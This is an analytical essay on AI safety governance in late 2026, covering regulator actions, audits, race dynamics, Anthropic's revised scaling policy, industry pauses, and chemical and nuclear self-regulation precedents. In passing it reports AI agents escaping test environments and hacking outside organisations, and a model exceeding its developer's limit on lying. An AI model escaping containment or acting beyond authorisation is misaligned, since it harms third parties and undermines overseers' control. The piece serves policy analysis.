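The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models.

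A subpoena collects evidence and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It would not need to find a false statement to bring an unfairness case.

California went further when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This allegation concerns OpenAI's conduct more than its statements. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the attack, so California will need other evidence about that. The allegations remain unproved, but unlike METR, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI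 to hand over its records.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Agents from both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they test and contain their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the AI Act. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to impose its fines, the largest available, for the hacks that prompted the investigations.

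### Would compulsory audits become a checklist, or a shield?

One objection to compulsory audits is that they turn into paperwork. A company writes procedures that are easy to document, the auditor ticks them off, and nobody tries to break the safeguards. The Illinois law could allow this, because it requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring AI safety experts but does not specify how much of the audit those experts must do. An accounting firm could probably meet a strict reading of the law with one specialist and a large team of document checkers.

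Brundage and colleagues share the worry about a "checkbox exercise". They would let auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, change the scope when they find something unexpected, and protect their criteria from companies that might try to game them. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good the audits are. Illinois requires none of this, but its law doesn't prevent an auditor from working that way.

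Even a checklist would catch some failures. xAI released a model that had exceeded the company's own limit on lying, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework appeared to require. An auditor with a copy of each company's framework would have found both problems without expertise in AI. The auditor would also have had to describe any material deviation in a report that the company must publish. A checklist is much less useful against dangers that the framework doesn't mention.

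The other objection is that a company will use a clean audit to defend itself after an accident. Illinois law gives audited companies no formal immunity, and its duties do not replace those under other laws. This is safer than Fathom's proposal to give certified companies some protection from lawsuits. Still, a judge or jury may think better of a company that passed its audits, and a clean report would help the company argue that it made its safety statements in good faith.

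Brundage and colleagues favour some legal protection for people who carry out safety research and audits in good faith, as long as they follow established best practices and the protection does not create a "liability gap" that leaves nobody responsible for harm. Without this protection, which need not extend to the developer, auditors might write reports too cautious to be useful.

How much a clean audit should help the developer depends on what the auditor examined. Illinois makes auditors describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so if the auditor never tested the safeguard that failed, a victim's lawyer could point that out. A finding that the company followed its own framework would also be a poor defense against a lawsuit alleging that the framework was too weak.

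## Whether competition lowers safety standards and common rules can stop it

An audit can show that a company followed its own rules, but all companies could pass their audits while weakening those rules. Precautions take time and money, so a company that skips them may overtake one that doesn't. How far companies cut precautions depends on how much they gain by being first and what happens to them if someone notices the cuts.

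### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem, in which several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

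A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets between 0 and 1, depending on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Because a win is worth about 0.9, the team gains about 0.009. It also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The team therefore benefits from the cut, and its rival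 has the same reason to make one. Both stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut would each be 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although neither team wants one.

Applying the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to other cases, again with capabilities between 0 and 1, gives these chances of disaster:

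| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than carelessness. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, if capabilities ranged from 0 to 4 and enmity was 0.5, going from two teams to five would lower the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

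Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak may skip precautions to improve its chance of winning. When every team's capability is known to all, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose without falling behind. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

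The dangerous information in this race is about who is ahead. Outside evaluators may reveal some of it when they publish what models can do, but they can also provide evidence that rivals are keeping an agreed level of safety, which could make it easier for a company to keep its own promise. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and that teams which trust each other could agree to be safer than the equilibrium.

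The percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a simplified model in which the race happens once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. Real companies sell one AI system after another and can learn from a small accident. Companies that haven't won a race can also cause damage, as OpenAI did with a research prototype in July 2026.

Other race models make different assumptions about who suffers from an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers spend more and move more slowly, but a careless developer bears the risk of its own accidents, which gives it some reason to hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe hits everyone, and competitors race no matter how large it is. A company that expects its rival to go ahead anyway cannot escape a shared catastrophe by being careful.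 So warning executives about greater dangers may not slow them down unless they also have reason to think their rivals will slow down.

### Two companies and an inspector

A smaller example shows what a common rule would have to do. Two companies each decide whether to take full precautions before releasing a model. If both are careful, each earns 3. If one cuts corners, it earns 4 by releasing first, and the careful company earns 1. If both cut corners, neither gets ahead, and accidents and lost trust leave each with 2. A rule then imposes a penalty of 2 on any company caught cutting corners.

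| What one company can expect to earn | If its rival is careful | If its rival cuts corners |
|---|---:|---:|
| It is careful | 3 | 1 |
| It cuts corners, and there is no rule | 4 | 2 |
| It cuts corners, with a 20% chance of a penalty | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| It cuts corners, with a 70% chance of a penalty | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners, but each can earn 1 more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Without a rule, both will cut corners. If a rule imposes a penalty of 2 on violators who are caught, companies do better by being careful only if the chance of being caught is above one half. Self-reporting might catch 20% of violations, which is too few to deter companies, while inspectors might catch 70%, which is enough.

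A bigger penalty can make up for poor detection. At a 20% chance of being caught, any penalty above 5 would be enough. But a company that has to report itself has more reason to keep quiet as the penalty grows, so the chance of detection may fall. A penalty can also be too small to deter violations even when detection is certain. New York's $1 million fine for a first violation cannot by itself deter a company that gains more than that from cutting a corner.

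Inspectors can also punish the wrong company. If they caught 70% of careless companies but also penalised 10% of careful ones, a careful company would expect to lose 0.2 and would still be better off than a careless one. If they penalised 30% of careful ones, it wouldn't be. A common rule that AI companies must run the tests they promise could work now, because inspectors can check this fairly reliably. Under a rule that models must behave well when they detect no monitoring, inspectors would punish companies more or less at random.

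#### When a rival stays outside the rule

If the 70% rule binds only one of the companies, the other faces no penalty and cuts corners. The bound company still does better by being careful, since it earns 1 instead of 0.6. But it would have earned 2 without any rule, so the rule leaves it worse off and its rival better off.

If the rule is voluntary, the careful company will probably leave, and both will cut corners. If it is a law, the company has to stay careful, but it has good reason to lobby for repeal. Customers may also move to the outsider's less careful product. How much the careful company loses depends on how good that product is. Its earnings fall to 1 because the outsider can take its customers, and an outsider whose models were two years behind could not take many of them.

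AI companies also face this choice again with every model, which can help keep them careful. A company can promise to be careful for as long as its rival is. If the rival then cuts corners, it gains 1 once but loses 1 in every later round, because both companies now earn 2 instead of 3. A rival that cares enough about the future will stay careful even without a penalty. This only works if each company can quickly find out what the other did without relying on the other's own account.

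### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some safety frameworks already contain something like this promise. OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote, and GovAI traces how it broadened. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required much less, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to act.

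Such a clause is more likely to let a company lower its own safeguards than to stop a rival from cutting corners, although it might deter a rival that knew its advantage would not last. OpenAI must still stay more protective than that rival, but the least careful of the capable developers then determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. The clauses also rely on each company's own judgement of what its rivals are doing. A company under pressure to release a model could easily persuade itself that a rival's unpublished safeguards were worse than they were. The clauses show how companies expected competition to affect them, but they are weaker evidence of the effect it has had.

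There is some evidence that companies have cut the time they allow for safety tests. OpenAI had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 it was giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, relaying Financial Times reporting. OpenAI said automated tools were doing more of the work. That could be true, and a shorter test is not always worse. But one tester called the change "reckless", and SecureBio's time with Astra more than a year later was just as short.

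### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The most discussed case is Anthropic's. Its original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the necessary safety measures in place in time, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

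Anthropic gave several reasons:

- Some of the protections it had planned might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible".
- The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which meant that Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
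- It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly.

Anthropic also argues in its new policy that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause.

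Only some of these reasons mention rivals, but a company with no rivals could have dealt with the others by pausing for as long as it needed to build the protections or improve the tests. Competition made such a pause too damaging. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from Anthropic, and a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons might also blame its competitors.

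Anthropic changed its plans for more dangerous models but kept all the safeguards it was already using. In its old policy, it promised that before using a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it would explain how it had made the risks acceptable. In the new one, it instead recommends that the whole industry provide a similar explanation and have security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. GovAI describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both follow the new policy, each could wait indefinitely for the other to strengthen its safeguards.

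People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the policy was more binding than that. A reader replied that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy was binding.

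Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. This may be the most serious drawback of the change. A promise to be careful for as long as others are has little effect if nobody believes it, and Anthropic had been the company most likely to be believed. GovAI also worries that others will use the change as an excuse, but concludes on balance that an honest policy is better than one the company would not have followed. The new policy contains one promise that could raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable.

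### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders expected competition to raise standards as well as lower them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how recruitment can raise them. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that once a few have, those companies "become much more interested". Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. In the two-company example, the careful company then earns more than 1 because it attracts better staff and more customers.

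Anthropic offers its first safety framework as an example of one company leading others to adopt safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies also copied Anthropic's filters for questions about biological weapons. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's claim, but governments also pressed the companies for safety commitments in 2023 and 2024. It is hard to say how many would have published frameworks if Anthropic had not. Zhu's comparison of successive versions found that several companies later weakened their frameworks.

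Competition could be raising some safety standards while lowering others. A recruit or a journalist can see whether a company has published a framework, but not whether its staff spent two days or two weeks attacking a safeguard. Competition for reputation should therefore improve the parts of safety work that outsiders can see, while competition for speed weakens the rest. If so, outside evaluators could strengthen the race to the top by showing more of this work to the public, especially if they were willing to compare companies. METR's reluctance to compare the four developers in its report gave them less reason to compete on safety.

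Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic objection that when Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable models to influence its rivals, it also pushes them to build more capable models. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as he thinks they are, the influence doesn't justify the added pressure. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want. Amodei concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field, and says the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens the argument that Anthropic has to stay at the front for safety.

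### Companies that slowed down anyway

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model while its rivals carried on, which no company would do in a strict race to the bottom. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI paused again in September and then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

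The simplest explanation is that, after the July accident, a second attack on an outside company could have harmed OpenAI far more than losing two weeks of training. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses show that a company may slow down on its own after a frightening accident, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so before one.

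Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its next models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up, since its best models were clearly ahead. Anthropic instead released updates to its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, in November. On 30 November, it announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no accident had prompted this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

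Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading proves little, especially as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will always punish a delay.

The six weeks are a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They matter less given how much the work has sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six of 26 weeks would still make about 50% more progress than in the same half-year a year earlier. Anthropic was also under pressure from people it had once counted as allies. More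 than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

The same announcement gives a rough measure of how much competition limits the delays Anthropic will accept. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic will try 14 days. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the company's existing delays "costly". Part of the difference may just be caution about an untested idea, but the company seems willing to wait about a fifth as long on its own as it would if everyone had to wait.

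The Chinese company Moonshot also gave up some capability when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it later published. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The sacrifice was limited, since the previous model had scored 33% and few customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers. But no rival had forced Moonshot to make it. This suggests that companies will accept a precaution that weakens a dangerous skill, but it doesn't show that they would accept one that makes the whole product worse or delays its release.

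These cases fit a milder version of the race to the bottom, in which companies take precautions that are cheap, visible or urgent after an accident, and say openly that they would take more if their rivals had to do the same. The cases rule out the simplest version, in which companies drop every precaution that a rival drops.

### Two industries that wrote common rules

Other industries have tried to solve this problem by agreeing on rules, with very different results.

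In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which the industry's main trade association required all its members to adopt. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. They assessed their own progress, and the programme required no outside checks and had no explicit penalties for falling behind.

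King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies using the emissions data that American factories must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

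The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that it made accidents less likely at members' plants. A company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. That would help explain the difference, and it is a reason to expect voluntary AI rules to work better against accidents that harm the developer than those that harm others.

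The nuclear industry went much further. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known account of INPO, takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. Teams of inspectors, including engineers on loan from other companies, visited each plant every year or two, watched the staff at work and rated the plant. INPO shared the ratings with the chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. A poor rating could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

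Embarrassment did not always get plants to improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the directors of the plant's operating company a harsh assessment of its management, and its top executives left. INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's power to close plants, even if that power was rarely used.

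American nuclear plants became much more reliable over this period, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because the government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and there were no plants outside the institute to compare with.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | Outside teams visited every plant | Each company hires its own auditor |
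| Sanctions | None spelled out | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance costs, and a regulator that could close the plant | None |
| Membership | Members of one trade association, with many chemical companies outside it | Every American company running a nuclear plant | Six companies |
| Competition between members | Direct | Very little, since most were local monopolies | Direct |

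The Accord is somewhat better on inspection than Responsible Care was, because it will at least involve an outside inspector. But it has nothing like INPO's sanctions or membership. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could improve the inspections, but like the Accord, it would have no regulator above it.

The last row of the table may be the most important. When INPO began, most electricity companies had a territory to themselves, so a company could not take its neighbours' customers by running its reactor carelessly. Companies could also share lessons from accidents without helping a competitor. AI companies sell to the same customers, and a month's lead can be very valuable. They therefore have a stronger incentive to neglect safety, and an INPO for AI would probably need larger penalties to get the same result.

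The AI industry might also have less shared fear to draw on than the nuclear industry did. After the July break-in, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the accident had been its own. Nuclear companies did not need to be told this, because they expected the public to blame all of them for any one company's accident. Customers who lose trust in one AI company can switch to another, so an accident at one company may even help its rivals. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the kind of monitoring Amodei proposes does not work without the threat of government fines. He also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. INPO's history supports him on the need for a government threat, but it also suggests that an industry body can do most of the inspecting once that threat exists.

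### Foreign developers and open weights

A law binding every American company would still not cover developers abroad. ABC News reports Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead. A 90-day wait before each new generation of models would erase the lead after two to four generations, if Chinese developers did not wait and American ones did no other useful work while they waited.

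How much this matters depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years, longer than any American lead could provide. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that an authoritarian state would build the most powerful AI first. He would keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement with it. In the two-company example, these restrictions make the outsider a weaker competitor.

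There is a Cold War precedent for this kind of cooperation. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from the Soviet bloc and the West set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends engineers from one country to review plants in another. But Soviet and American power stations were not competing for customers or, for the most part, for military advantage. An agreement on AI would need much more intrusive inspection, which Brundage and colleagues did not consider feasible in January 2026.

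Countries can bind some foreign companies without a treaty. The European Union's rules apply to any developer that puts a covered model on the European market, wherever it is based, so a Chinese company has to comply if it wants European customers. This works best on companies that earn revenue there by selling access to their models, and much less well on those that mainly sell at home or give their models away.

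Open-weight models cause a further difficulty because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If an inspector finds a fault a month later, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already downloaded. A penalty may still deter the developer from future carelessness, but checks meant to prevent harm have to come before release. Moonshot's approach suits these models better than refusals do because a user can't recover a skill the model never learned, though someone with the missing material and enough computing power could still try to teach it.

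Inspection is easier in one respect, because a government could test a foreign open-weight model for dangerous abilities without its developer's cooperation. It would know that a rival was outside the rule, and roughly how far behind it was. American companies could then keep their safeguards until a comparable model appeared, instead of relaxing them because they suspected one was coming.
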